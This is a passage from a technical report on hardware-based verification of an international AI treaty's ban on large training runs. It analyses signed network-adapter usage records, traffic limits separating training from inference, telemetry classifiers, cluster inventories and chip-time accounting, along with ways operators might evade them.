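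Signatures and record numbers would have exposed both faults without any hashes. The hashes matter more if someone steals the adapter's key later. A thief could sign a new version of record 8,114, but could not make it match the hash in a copy of record 8,115 that the verifier already holds.

### A trusted network adapter

The nearest working hardware comes from research on distributed systems in which some machines may send false messages to others. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi et al., 2025) presents a network adapter that attests every message it sends. It provides two guarantees. Transferable authentication lets anyone in the system who receives a message, even second-hand, verify which device produced it. Non-equivocation prevents a device from sending conflicting statements to different recipients.

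TNIC puts a small circuit between the server's memory and the network. The adapters at the two ends of a connection share a secret key. For each outgoing message, the circuit computes an HMAC over the message, a counter and the device's identity, attaches the 64-byte result and increases the counter. The receiving adapter repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the results match and the counter has the next expected value.

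The researchers modelled this protocol in Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. Tamarin proved that an adapter in the model never accepts forged, repeated or out-of-order messages. The proof does not cover the hardware code itself, but that code is only 2,114 lines long, short enough that a suspicious government could feasibly read it. A version that ran the whole application and its operating system in a protected area of the server's processor had about 2.3 million lines.

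TNIC took 23 microseconds to attest a short message, including 16 to move data to and from the card. This was at least twice as fast as doing the same work in a processor's protected area. Sending attested messages took 3 to 20 times as long as sending messages over ordinary RDMA, and the delay grew with message size because the adapter cannot split an HMAC calculation into parallel parts. In tests of complete applications, TNIC had up to six times the throughput of the processor-based versions, but those tests ran on servers without the card and used software delays to imitate it.

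Such delays would seriously slow training traffic, but 23 microseconds is negligible for an adapter that signs one record a minute. One of the test applications, a log that allows additions but no changes, closely resembles a series of usage records. It gives each entry an attestation and a number higher than the previous entry's, so the log can be stored in ordinary memory that an attacker controls. With the imitated delays, it added 158,000 entries a second.

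TNIC's main addition to usage records would be its counter. Without a counter that the operator cannot wind back, an operator could copy the adapter's storage at 15:00, let the adapter sign record 8,113 for a busy hour, then restore the copy and have the adapter sign a second record 8,113 for a quiet hour. Both signatures would be valid, and the operator could show each version to a different verifier. To catch this, verifiers would have to compare the latest hashes they hold.

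TNIC's shared keys would not suit an outside verifier, because anyone who can check an HMAC can also create one. A verifier holding the key could forge a record and blame the operator. Giantsidi and colleagues avoid this by keeping the keys inside trusted adapters, but a treaty partner would want a public-key signature that it can check on its own equipment. TNIC's counter numbers messages and does not add up bytes, so byte totals would still have to come from elsewhere. The prototype uses 100-gigabit cards and supports at most 32 connections per card, while NVIDIA's datasheet lists BlueField-4 at 800 gigabits a second. The researchers assume that attackers control the server's software but have not tampered with the card's physical package, whereas an operator would have the card in its own building for years.

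### Breaks with innocent causes

Adapters that nobody has tampered with still restart, lose power, have imperfect clocks and need new firmware. Each of these can break a chain of records, so the record format has to allow for them.

After a restart, the adapter needs the number and hash of its last record. It should save them before releasing the record, because a power cut between release and saving could make it issue the same number twice, which looks like fraud. If it saves first, the worst result is a number with no record. On starting up, the adapter would increase its restart number and sign a short record that contains the last saved hash and, if known, the cause of the restart. At one record a minute, the adapter would save about 526,000 times a year. Repeated rewriting wears out flash memory, so the adapter would have to spread these writes over many blocks.

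The verifier should send a new challenge after every restart, because the operator may have changed the firmware while the adapter was off.

Petrie and Aarne say that hardware that checks time-based rules needs accurate timekeeping. A clock with a typical error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, which is harmless. A clock that runs 10 per cent slow would record an hour's job as 54 minutes and weaken a cap on machine-hours. The operator could cause such an error if the adapter takes its time from the operator's servers. The verifier can check for this by asking the adapter to include its clock reading in each signed answer. If two challenges a day apart each bring an answer within a second, the verifier can calculate the clock's rate to within about 0.002 per cent. When the adapter corrects its clock, it should record the correction so that periods don't overlap or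 leave an unexplained gap.

Firmware updates are harder to handle because under DICE, any change to the first firmware (even a security patch) creates a new identifier and new keys. The Trusted Computing Group leaves it to manufacturers to connect the old identity with the new one. DMTF expects a device to have a hardware identity key that stays the same whatever firmware is running, so a certificate based on that key can show that the old and new record keys belong to the same adapter. The old firmware could end its part of the chain with a record containing the new firmware's hash, and the new firmware would begin its part with the hash of that final record.

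The verifier would normally approve a new version before the operator installs it. An urgent security patch might not leave time for that, so the parties may want to allow a few days of provisional records.

Innocent breaks would be common in a large fleet. If each of 100,000 adapters restarted once a month, the verifier would see about 3,300 breaks a day, too many to investigate by hand. A limit on unrecorded time would be more practical. At five minutes per restart, the breaks would total about 280 adapter-hours a day out of 2.4 million, or 0.01 per cent. The verifier could accept that amount and investigate any adapter or group of adapters that repeatedly exceeds its share.

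### Storage and signatures that last

The sample record covered an hour, but a verifier may want one every minute. Each one-minute record can fit in 256 bytes. A signature from P-384, the elliptic-curve algorithm on NVIDIA's current adapters, takes 96 bytes, and the previous record's hash takes 48. That leaves 112 bytes, which is enough for the identifiers, times and totals.

A fleet of 100,000 adapters would produce 256 × 1,440 × 100,000 ≈ 36.9 billion bytes of records a day, or about 37 gigabytes. That is 13.5 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. The whole fleet would send about 0.43 megabytes a second. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full log of the operations on 100,000 accelerators would grow by a gigabyte a second, about 2,300 times as fast. The verifier would have to check some 1,700 signatures a second, which a few ordinary processors could handle.

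A treaty may require records to stay trustworthy for decades, which makes signatures harder to plan for. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) says the two AI companies had restricted access to their findings about cryptographic weaknesses. A record format should therefore name its signature algorithm and let the parties replace it. SPDM already lets the two sides choose an algorithm at the start of an exchange, and version 1.4 includes two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, designed to resist quantum computers. Current adapters are behind version 1.4. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) gives P-384 as the only signature algorithm, and the BlueField-4 datasheet lists only SPDM versions 1.1 and 1.2.

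The newer signatures are also much larger. A mid-strength ML-DSA signature takes 3,309 bytes, so signing every record with it would raise the daily volume from 37 to about 500 gigabytes. Because each hash in the chain depends on all earlier records, one signature on the last record of each hour covers the whole hour. Signing hourly would reduce the daily volume to about 31 gigabytes, less than with a P-384 signature on every record. DMTF similarly recommends signing firmware measurements once, at the end of a series of requests. With hourly signing, a power cut could leave up to an hour of records unsigned.

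The chain also helps protect old records. Before a signature algorithm becomes unsafe, the adapter can sign its latest hash with a new algorithm, and that single signature covers the entire history for as long as the hash function remains secure. The device's own certificate is harder to renew. On BlueField-3 it sits in write-protected memory, so if its signature algorithm becomes unsafe, the parties may have to certify every adapter again in person or replace the hardware.

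## What traffic totals show about training and inference

A valid signature ties a byte total to one adapter, but the verifier still has to work out what the server was doing. Even if every counter is right and every record arrives, the verifier can enforce the no-training rule only if training and inference produce clearly different totals. Conventional large-scale training usually produces at least a thousand times as much traffic as inference, but newer training methods narrow that gap, and some ordinary inference produces as much traffic as training.

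### Why training sends more data

Most large training runs use data parallelism, which means keeping many copies of the model and giving each copy different training data. Every copy repeats the same step many thousands of times:

1. In the forward pass, it makes predictions from a batch of data.
2. In the backward pass, it calculates how each weight should change to improve those predictions. These values are the gradients, and there is one for every weight.
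3. It averages its gradients with those of all the other copies, then adjusts its weights.

Without the averaging, the copies would diverge into separate models. Because every weight has a gradient, each copy has to exchange at least as much data as it contains, often every few seconds. AMD, which makes accelerators, describes the result as highly synchronised bursts, unlike the irregular traffic of an ordinary data centre.

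Inference needs only the forward pass. A copy of the model receives a prompt and returns a reply, and it needs nothing from the copies that serve other customers. The group of accelerators that share a copy may exchange a lot of data in both inference and training, so only the traffic between groups distinguishes the two.

### How much traffic one step takes

A ring all-reduce averages gradients around a ring of servers. Suppose each of N servers holds a full copy of the model and G bytes of gradients, and divides those gradients into N equal pieces.

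1. Each server sends one piece to the next server, which adds its own values and passes on the sum in the following round. After N − 1 rounds, every server holds one finished piece with the total from all N servers.
2. The servers pass the finished pieces around the ring. After another N − 1 rounds, every server has all of them and can divide by N to get the average.

A server sends G/N bytes in each of 2(N − 1) rounds, so:

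bytes sent per step = 2(N − 1) × G/N = [2(N − 1)/N] × G

Each server receives as much as it sends. With two servers, each sends G. With 16, each sends 1.875 × G, and the amount approaches but never reaches 2 × G as more servers join. Adding servers to a large run therefore barely changes the traffic recorded for any one server, while doubling the size of the model doubles that traffic.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, apply this kind of reasoning to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, G is 1.342 terabytes, so the ring formula has each copy of the model in a large cluster sending about 2.68 terabytes per step. If a step takes 10 seconds, that is 268 gigabytes a second in each direction. Sarbakysh and Moskvin instead count 1.342 terabytes sent and the same amount received, or about 260 gigabytes a second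 for both directions together. This factor of two makes little difference to the comparison. If the copy fills a rack of 72 accelerators, each accelerator's share of the 268 gigabytes a second is 3.7, about 4 per cent of what its ConnectX adapters could carry one way in a GB300 rack.

The estimate for inference with the same model assumes that each accelerator produces 10,000 tokens a second, roughly the upper end of what current hardware achieves. The rack then produces 720,000 tokens a second. At two bytes per token, it sends 1.44 megabytes a second, so training sends about 190,000 times as much.

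Few services today pack tokens as tightly as two bytes each. If the rack streams its replies with the 200 bytes of packaging per token assumed for server 17, it sends 144 megabytes a second and the ratio falls to about 1,900. That ratio would still be large enough to distinguish conventional training from inference, but the extra packaging changes the limit the verifier can set by a factor of about a hundred.

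### A test on four accelerators

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the difference on real machines in July 2026. Aaron Scher, who had proposed such limits with Thiergart two years earlier, supervised the work. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100 accelerators. A 100-gigabit Ethernet link joined the servers and could carry 12.5 gigabytes a second each way.

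Two of the workloads broke the no-training rule. One continued training Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, for 400 steps on web text. The other did the same with a version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Each accelerator stored only part of the model, so the servers had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step.

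Three workloads were examples of permitted inference. Llama 2 70B answered written instructions with replies of up to 1,024 tokens, Stable Diffusion XL made images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and Wan 2.2 made video clips about five seconds long.

Both training runs averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, at least 100,000 times less. Dell's *Network efficiency* reports training traffic of the same order of magnitude. When servers fine-tuned (further trained) the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each averaged about 1.15 gigabytes a second in each direction, with peaks around five times higher.

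The ratio in the Azure test is partly due to the inference server's light load. The server received one text request every two seconds and wrote about 500 words in reply to each, or about 330 tokens a second. Server 17 in the sample record produces 60 times as many. It still sends only 14.4 gigabytes an hour, which is one five-hundredth of the 7.2 terabytes an hour that a server would send while training at 2 gigabytes a second.

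A bigger weakness is that the inference models all fitted inside one server, whereas commercial services often spread a model over many. The test also left out common optimisations such as caching, and it didn't cover experimental research or scientific computing, which use accelerators differently. The monitoring program watched only the main Ethernet port and the connections inside each server. It ran as ordinary software on the operator's machines, a version Sarbakysh and Moskvin call "trivially spoofable". They are fairly confident of the general conclusion and less confident of the details, which seems reasonable for an experiment with four accelerators.

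### Where to set the limit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second between servers, and another alert when a server's traffic passes 2 gigabytes in an hour. For steady traffic the hourly alert is stricter, because 2 gigabytes an hour averages only 0.56 megabytes per second. They chose these limits largely by looking at graphs of their own runs, and say a different cluster would need different values.

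Text and video stayed well below the limit. Image generation came closer, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second with one request every two seconds. If traffic rises in proportion to requests, one image a second would exceed the limit. Server 17 in the sample record would also exceed it, even though it only answers text requests. Its traffic averages 4 megabytes a second, which is seven times the hourly alert threshold. The proposed procedure lets operators negotiate a higher limit if they can show that they need more bandwidth.

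Loading a model causes another kind of false alarm, because a server has to fetch the weights before it can answer anything. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, which is 70 times the hourly alert threshold. A hard limit of 1 megabyte a second would stretch the loading to about 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest permitting rare bursts, judging the total over a longer period, or passing the weights through a server that the verifier trusts to check them. Separate totals for bytes sent and received would also help, because loading moves data in one direction while an all-reduce sends as much as it receives.

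Their monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, but the bursts of an all-reduce last milliseconds. An operator could time its bursts to fall between readings, and only the hourly alert would detect them. This is less of a problem for usage records because the adapter's counter never goes down, so a burst between two readings still raises the second one. But an hourly record doesn't show when traffic was sent within the hour, so 2 gigabytes sent in one burst looks the same as 2 gigabytes sent evenly. One-minute records would usually show the difference.

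A limit can also physically restrict traffic instead of triggering an alarm. The software company Red Hat (2025) found that a faster network between servers with H100 accelerators tripled their training throughput, which suggests that a slow network quickly becomes the bottleneck. An operator could accept the slowdown and train for longer, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't consider this a serious problem because they expect a sensible limit to slow training by roughly a factor of 100.

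A DPU could enforce such a limit as well as report on it. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering company Amodo Design prototyped this in 2026, using DPUs to limit bandwidth for each tray of accelerators. They call the prototype a success and cite it as support for their own work, but give no speeds or test results. It is the most similar known work to an attested usage record, because it puts the control in the same device. It would still need a way to cover traffic that bypasses the DPU.

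### Training that communicates less

The obvious way around a bandwidth limit is to average the copies less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each copy trains alone for many steps, perhaps 500, before the copies average the changes they have built up. Averaging every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of about 500.

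Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B across two servers, once with ordinary training and once with DiLoCo, which averaged every 500 steps. The ordinary run moved more than 10 terabytes between the servers at a steady 2 gigabytes a second. The DiLoCo run moved about 100 gigabytes, in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second with no traffic between them. Their alert still detected the DiLoCo run because each burst was at least 150 times the limit.

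The ring formula helps explain why the hourly alert would catch it too. With two servers, each has to send G every time they average, which is 16 gigabytes for an eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. That is eight times the hourly alert threshold, so to stay below it, the servers could average no more than once every eight hours.

This was a basic version of DiLoCo on a small model, and the comparison is different for a rack. The table applies the formula to the 671-billion-parameter model, assuming one copy per rack, many racks and a step every 10 seconds. The third row reflects later versions of DiLoCo, which compress the changes before sending them.

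| What the rack is doing | Average sent |
|---|---|
| Training, averaging at every step | 268 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, averaging every 500 steps | 537 MB/s |
| DiLoCo, also compressed to four bits per parameter | 134 MB/s |
| Inference, 200 bytes per token | 144 MB/s |
| Inference, 2 bytes per token | 1.4 MB/s |

Compressed DiLoCo sends slightly less data than an inference rack that streams its replies in the usual wasteful packaging, so no limit on average traffic could allow that inference and exclude that training. If the rack instead sends compact replies and a gateway outside the counted boundary adds the packaging, the verifier can set the limit at 2 megabytes a second, which would slow compressed DiLoCo about 67-fold.

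The table assumes, in a cheater's favor, that training with rare, compressed averaging across many racks produces as good a model as ordinary training does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether anyone could train a dangerous model with so little traffic. They expect that further progress in distributed training may reduce the traffic it needs to below their limits.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a looser limit. Lucid, a company working on AI verification, would allow each 72-accelerator rack 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second in each direction, averaged over a minute. It estimates that a rack serving a six-trillion-parameter model would receive 5 to 6 megabytes of text a second, including packaging, or 30 to 60 megabytes a second if customers sent many images. The limit would be at least twice the heaviest of these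 loads. Lucid estimates that training a 60-trillion-parameter model under the limit would take at least 350 times as many accelerator-hours as without it.

This differs from the table, in which compressed DiLoCo needs only 134 megabytes a second and would run about 7 per cent slower under Lucid's limit, because of the size of the model. Ordinary DiLoCo needs every group of fast-linked accelerators to hold a complete copy of the model. By Lucid's figures, training takes 8 to 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the 671-billion-parameter model needs 5.4 to 10.7 terabytes and fits in the 13.5 terabytes of fast accelerator memory in a GB200 rack. A single copy of the 60-trillion-parameter model would need 36 to 71 such racks. With the model split across racks, intermediate results would have to cross the restricted links at every step, and averaging less often would not reduce that traffic.

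Lucid would also send inference requests to racks at random, so that an operator could not reliably pass intermediate results from one particular rack to another. This random routing should hinder DiLoCo much less, because an averaged update is useful to every rack that receives it. Lucid acknowledges that its design gives weaker assurance for models smaller than today's largest. It had not built or tested the design when it published the brief, and it used an AI research tool to generate the estimates. The estimates also depend on the limit, and at 10 gigabits a second the 350-fold penalty would be 35-fold.

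A treaty that bans only models larger than any existing model could therefore set a loose limit, but a ban on all large training runs needs a much tighter one.

### Measuring the accelerator instead

Training also leaves traces inside the accelerator. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings once a second that NVIDIA's accelerators already supply, including power, temperature, memory in use and how busy the chip is. None of these readings exposes weights or data, and collecting them does not measurably slow the work.

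The corpus contains 1,404 runs on nine accelerator models, totaling about 117 accelerator-hours. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs were deliberate attempts to disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari used the readings to train a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 simple decision trees, to classify runs as training or not.

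The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It caught 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other workloads as training. It worked nearly as well with five seconds of readings as with thirty. Its accuracy fell on disguises that were new to it, and fell further when the evader could study earlier versions of the classifier.

A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent is a problem in a large facility. The 512 servers in server 17's hall hold 4,096 accelerators. If all of them were doing permitted inference, the classifier would flag about 125 at any moment. If one accelerator in a thousand were training, about 97 per cent of the alarms would still be false. The verifier can raise the threshold and miss more training, or it can wait for repeated alarms from many accelerators at once, since a large training run uses many. Waiting helps less if the errors are not independent,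 for example if the classifier repeatedly misclassifies the same unusual inference program.

The Azure test doesn't provide comparable error rates. Its thresholds separated every workload once the model had loaded, but it covered only three kinds of inference, far too few to estimate how often a real service would set off an alarm. However, conventional training and inference differ so much in network traffic that a verifier can tell them apart with a simple classifier.

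The two methods also have different weaknesses. Network totals miss training on a single chip, which sends nothing over the network, but accelerator readings can expose it. However, Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot switch off or falsify these readings, which would require protected hardware on every accelerator. The largest machines in their corpus had eight accelerators, so they did not test traffic between servers. A verifier with access to both could use the network totals to find large conventional runs and the accelerator readings to examine the remaining workloads.

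### Workloads that blur the line

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the weights to favour the better ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* points out that much of this work is itself inference and needs little communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name reinforcement learning as a weakness of bandwidth limits but did not test it. A verifier might look for deliveries of updated weights, which the machines making the attempts need from time to time. A complete set for the 671-billion-parameter model is 1.342 terabytes, which would take about three hours to deliver under Lucid's limit and nearly eight days at 2 megabytes a second. A server that seems to load a new model every day would be a reason to question its operator, although updates would be much harder to detect if the operator sent only small changes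 to the weights.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively few computing resources, also relies on small changes. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If the additional weights came to 0.1 per cent of the 671-billion-parameter model, averaging them at every 10-second step in a large cluster would take 268 megabytes a second per copy, well above any of the proposed limits. Averaging every 500 steps would take 0.54 megabytes a second, which is below even the 1 megabyte proposed after the Azure test. LoRA normally adapts an existing model, so a treaty aimed at new frontier models might allow it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want research on whether similar methods could train a model from scratch.

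The opposite error is to mistake inference for training. Madhavan (2026) argues in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* that the memory and arithmetic needed for long prompts force operators to split large models across many accelerators. The slides come from Lightmatter, which sells optical links and so has an interest in heavy traffic, but the point is standard. If operators split each layer, the accelerators have to combine their partial results with an all-reduce, as they do with gradients in training.

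Llama 2 70B, for example, has 80 layers and represents each token between layers as 8,192 numbers, which take up about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. Splitting every layer across two servers normally takes two all-reduces per layer, or 160 per token, so each server sends about 2.6 megabytes per token. At a modest 1,000 tokens a second, that is 2.6 gigabytes a second, as much as the Azure servers sent while training. If one server instead ran the first 40 layers and the other ran the rest, the first would send only 16 kilobytes per token. At the same speed, that is 16 megabytes a second, still 16 times the proposed limit.

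Other inference methods have a similar effect. Some services read the prompt on one server and write the reply on another, so the first server has to send the second its working memory of the prompt, called the KV cache. For Llama 2 70B, the cache takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token, so a 1,000-token prompt requires sending about 330 megabytes.

A threshold for a single server would therefore wrongly flag a lot of legitimate inference. A threshold makes sense only for traffic that crosses the boundary of the whole group of servers sharing a copy of the model, so the verifier has to know which servers belong to that group. An operator would have reason to declare large groups, because traffic inside a group doesn't count towards the limit.

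In the extreme case, training runs inside one rack with a single copy of the model, so N is 1 and the ring formula gives zero. The heavy traffic stays on NVLink, so the network adapters count little except incoming training data.

That incoming data looks much like prompts. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter, or 2.2 × 10^11 operations per token. A Vera Rubin rack that sustains 5 × 10^17 operations a second would process 2.3 million tokens a second. At two bytes per token, it would receive about 4.5 megabytes a second, comfortably within what Lucid expects an inference rack to receive. A rack training alone would send almost nothing, whereas server 17 in the sample record sent nearly five times as much as it received. That difference might reveal the training run, but an inference rack that processes long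 documents and answers each with a single word would also send far less than it receives.

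## Accounting for a whole cluster

A limit on traffic between groups of servers works only if the verifier has records from every adapter in every group. Suppose each of the 512 servers in server 17's hall has eight adapters for compute traffic and one DPU. The verifier should then receive 4,608 chains of records. If the operator installs one more adapter without declaring it, all 4,608 chains will still pass every check, because record numbers only reveal gaps in chains the verifier already knows about.

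### The inventory

The verifier has to start with an inventory that lists each adapter's public key, its server, the accelerators it serves and the switch port at the other end of its cable. Idle adapters should keep signing records that show zero bytes, so that the operator has to explain any missing records.

Most existing checks look for listed devices that have gone missing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a United States registry of exported chips. Officials would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send each chip to a nearby embassy or similar office. Serial numbers alone are weak evidence. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme fooled inspectors with non-working replica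 servers that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first, then confirming with cryptographic attestation from the powered-on chip. Adapters that sign usage records can already give that kind of proof.

Devices missing from the inventory are a bigger danger for usage records. To find them, an inspector has to start from the building, picking ports and racks at random and checking whether each adapter there is in the inventory. If a fraction p of the adapters is unlisted, k random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, a formula Cankaya and colleagues also use for random challenges on stored traffic. With 1 per cent unlisted, 300 checks find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If the hall had only one unlisted adapter, 300 checks would find it only about 7 per cent of the time, but a hidden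 training cluster would normally need many.

A worldwide inventory of clusters would take years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, measures clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. It calls for all clusters above 100 H100-equivalents to be monitored by day 100, and for those of 16 to 100 to be covered over the next two years. Two servers with eight H100s each would reach the lower threshold of 16.

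### Double-entry checking

Every byte that server 17 sends to server 18 should appear twice, as sent in server 17's records and as received in server 18's. To compare the two sets of records, the verifier needs a byte total for each peer, which the sample record did not include.

In the invented example below, four servers spend an hour on a small, permitted training job, passing updates around a ring.

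| Direction | Sender's record | Receiver's record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 18 | 900.0 GB | 899.1 GB | 0.1% |
| 18 to 19 | 900.0 GB | 898.2 GB | 0.2% |
| 19 to 20 | 900.0 GB | 630.0 GB | 30% |
| 20 to 17 | 900.0 GB | 899.6 GB | 0.04% |

If the records are correct, server 19 sent 270 gigabytes to server 20 that never reached server 20's listed adapters. But server 20 sent 900 gigabytes onwards, and in a ring all-reduce each server receives as much as it sends. Server 20 most likely received the missing 270 gigabytes through an adapter that isn't in the inventory, so an inspector would know to open that server first.

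A single total for the whole hall would hide this gap. If all 512 servers were this busy, they would send about 460 terabytes in the hour, and the missing 270 gigabytes would be 0.06 per cent of the total. Totals for each pair also make forgery harder, because a forger has to alter two devices' records consistently.

Smaller gaps often have innocent causes. Because the sender counts both a lost packet and its retransmission, losing 1 per cent of packets makes the sender's total about 1 per cent higher than the receiver's. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) describes a networking standard for AI and scientific computing with an optional switch feature, called packet trimming, that lets the destination detect dropped packets. If the receiver counted these packets, the count could account for part of the gap.

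Multicast makes the totals differ in the other direction. The sender transmits one copy, a switch duplicates it for three receivers, and the receivers together report three times what the sender reported. With in-network aggregation, the totals can't be compared directly. If a switch adds up updates from 16 servers and passes one result to the next switch, it sends on a sixteenth of what it received. The verifier therefore needs both the switch's records and a rule for how much smaller or larger the switch's output should be than its input.

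Clocks and counting methods add further noise. Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *CrossCheck*, compared the counters at both ends of links in a large cloud company's wide-area network, which joins distant sites. Over five-minute windows, the two ends differed by less than 4 per cent on 95 per cent of links. Traffic into and out of the same router agreed more closely, to within 0.21 per cent for 95 per cent of routers, because all the measurements were local. *Invariant Discovery for Networked Systems* (2026) reports a steady shortfall of about 2 per cent when comparing router counters with end-to-end traffic totals, because the two treat headers and sampling intervals differently.

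A verifier could correct a steady difference once it knew the cause, and could reduce timing errors by comparing longer periods. Two clocks one second apart can put a second of traffic in different periods, which is 0.3 per cent of five minutes but 0.03 per cent of an hour.

The tolerance still matters a great deal. With the 5 per cent that Krentsel and colleagues used, a server that sends 7.2 terabytes an hour could divert 360 gigabytes of it without exceeding the tolerance. That is 100 megabytes a second, a hundred times the bandwidth limit proposed after the Azure test. CrossCheck can use this tolerance because it is meant to detect accidents. It raised no false alarms in four weeks alongside a working network and caught the one known fault, partly by checking whether mismatches were widespread or confined to one router. A cheating operator would try to keep every mismatch small, so a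 treaty would need a much tighter tolerance, based on measurements inside data centres.

### Authenticated peers and encrypted clusters

An unlisted machine using server 20's network address could also explain server 19's missing data. Server 19 would then count the right number of peers while a fifth machine took part in the job. Ultra Ethernet's security layer encrypts traffic and authenticates addresses, which makes it harder for an intruder to use another machine's address. But the operator assigns the addresses, so the verifier needs each peer to prove that it holds a key from the inventory.

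The session-key scheme from Petrie and Aarne provides this proof through a protocol called encrypted cluster formation. Each server or accelerator has a monitoring device, which could be its network adapter:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, using their unique identities.
2. Each device reads this map and lists the devices it has to send to.
3. It obtains their public keys. It can ask an outside authority, which returns the keys with an approval certificate and perhaps a limit on bandwidth or time. Alternatively, it can look the keys up in a table it already holds.
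4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

In the four-server ring, server 19 would give its session key only to server 20's listed device, so an impostor at server 20's address would receive data it couldn't read. An adapter's authenticated peer count is the number of distinct devices to which it has given its key or whose keys it has accepted.

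The choice at step 3 determines how much the verifier learns in advance. An outside authority would see each cluster's layout before the job began and could refuse to add a seventeenth server if the cap were 16. With local tables, the verifier would have to work out the layout from the records afterwards.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI jobs often send the same data to many machines. An attacker who breaks into one device can use the keys stored there to read or imitate traffic from every device that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of their past traffic with their private keys, which would expose imitation but not eavesdropping.

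Once peers have reliable identities, the verifier can calculate the size of a cluster. It draws a line between each pair of servers that exchanged more data than the agreed minimum, then counts the servers that these lines connect, directly or through other servers. In a ring of 512 servers, each has only two peers, but the lines connect all 512.

Every server in the hall also exchanges traffic with the same storage machines and job scheduler, so a map that includes those machines would connect the whole hall even if each job used only one server. The verifier could leave declared service machines out of the map, but then one server could pass a training update to another by writing it to storage. Separate limits on traffic through storage would restrict this, with exceptions for loading models.

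### Accounting for chip time

Baker and colleagues propose a way to discover whether the operator has withheld any evidence. In their design, the accelerators sign a certificate for each job that includes the chip time used. An operator might hide one certificate, but if the verifier knows how many chips there are and that they ran almost continuously, the hidden job leaves a hole in the total:

chips × hours = declared job time + confirmed downtime + unexplained time

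The hall's 4,096 accelerators provide about 2.95 million accelerator-hours in 30 days. Suppose certificates cover 95 per cent of that time and confirmed repairs cover 3 per cent. The remaining 2 per cent is about 59,000 accelerator-hours. At the 4 × 10^14 operations per second assumed earlier, that is enough for 8.5 × 10^22 operations, less than 1 per cent of the European threshold. But for an operator with 100,000 accelerators, 2 per cent is 1.44 million accelerator-hours a month, enough to reach the threshold in under five months. An allowance in hours would therefore be safer than a percentage.

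Adapter records can supply some of this evidence, such as when each server was running and which job the operator assigned to it. They can't confirm downtime, because an operator could disconnect a server's adapters and keep using its accelerators. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on each server's power supply, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras.

An operator could also fill the hole by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. One of Baker and colleagues' remedies is to calculate how long each job should have taken:

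accelerator-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose a job needs 10^24 operations on chips with a peak of 10^15 per second. At 40 per cent utilisation it should take about 694,000 accelerator-hours, so a claim of one million would leave 306,000 unexplained. But utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on workload, hardware and programming, and byte counts can't be used to distinguish an honest operator with inefficient code from a cheat. Baker and colleagues propose offering such honest operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

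### One run declared as ten jobs

Even if every hour belongs to a declared job, the verifier may not know which jobs are part of the same training run. The operator could split a run at the European threshold, which takes 870,000 machine-hours, into ten declared jobs of 87,000 machine-hours, each starting from the weights the previous one saved. Every hour would be accounted for, and every job would comply with a cap of 100,000 machine-hours.

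Adding up jobs by customer catches the simplest version of this. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies total each customer's computing and compare it with the accelerator-hours billed. They also suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud, because customers could spread their work across several of them. The method is less useful for a developer that owns its data centre, because many of the developer's jobs really are unrelated.

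Petrie and Aarne's operation log instead tracks the data from job to job, in lists that the monitoring devices pass on and merge. First, each accelerator restarts, which clears its memory, and its monitoring device begins a new session with an operation count of zero.

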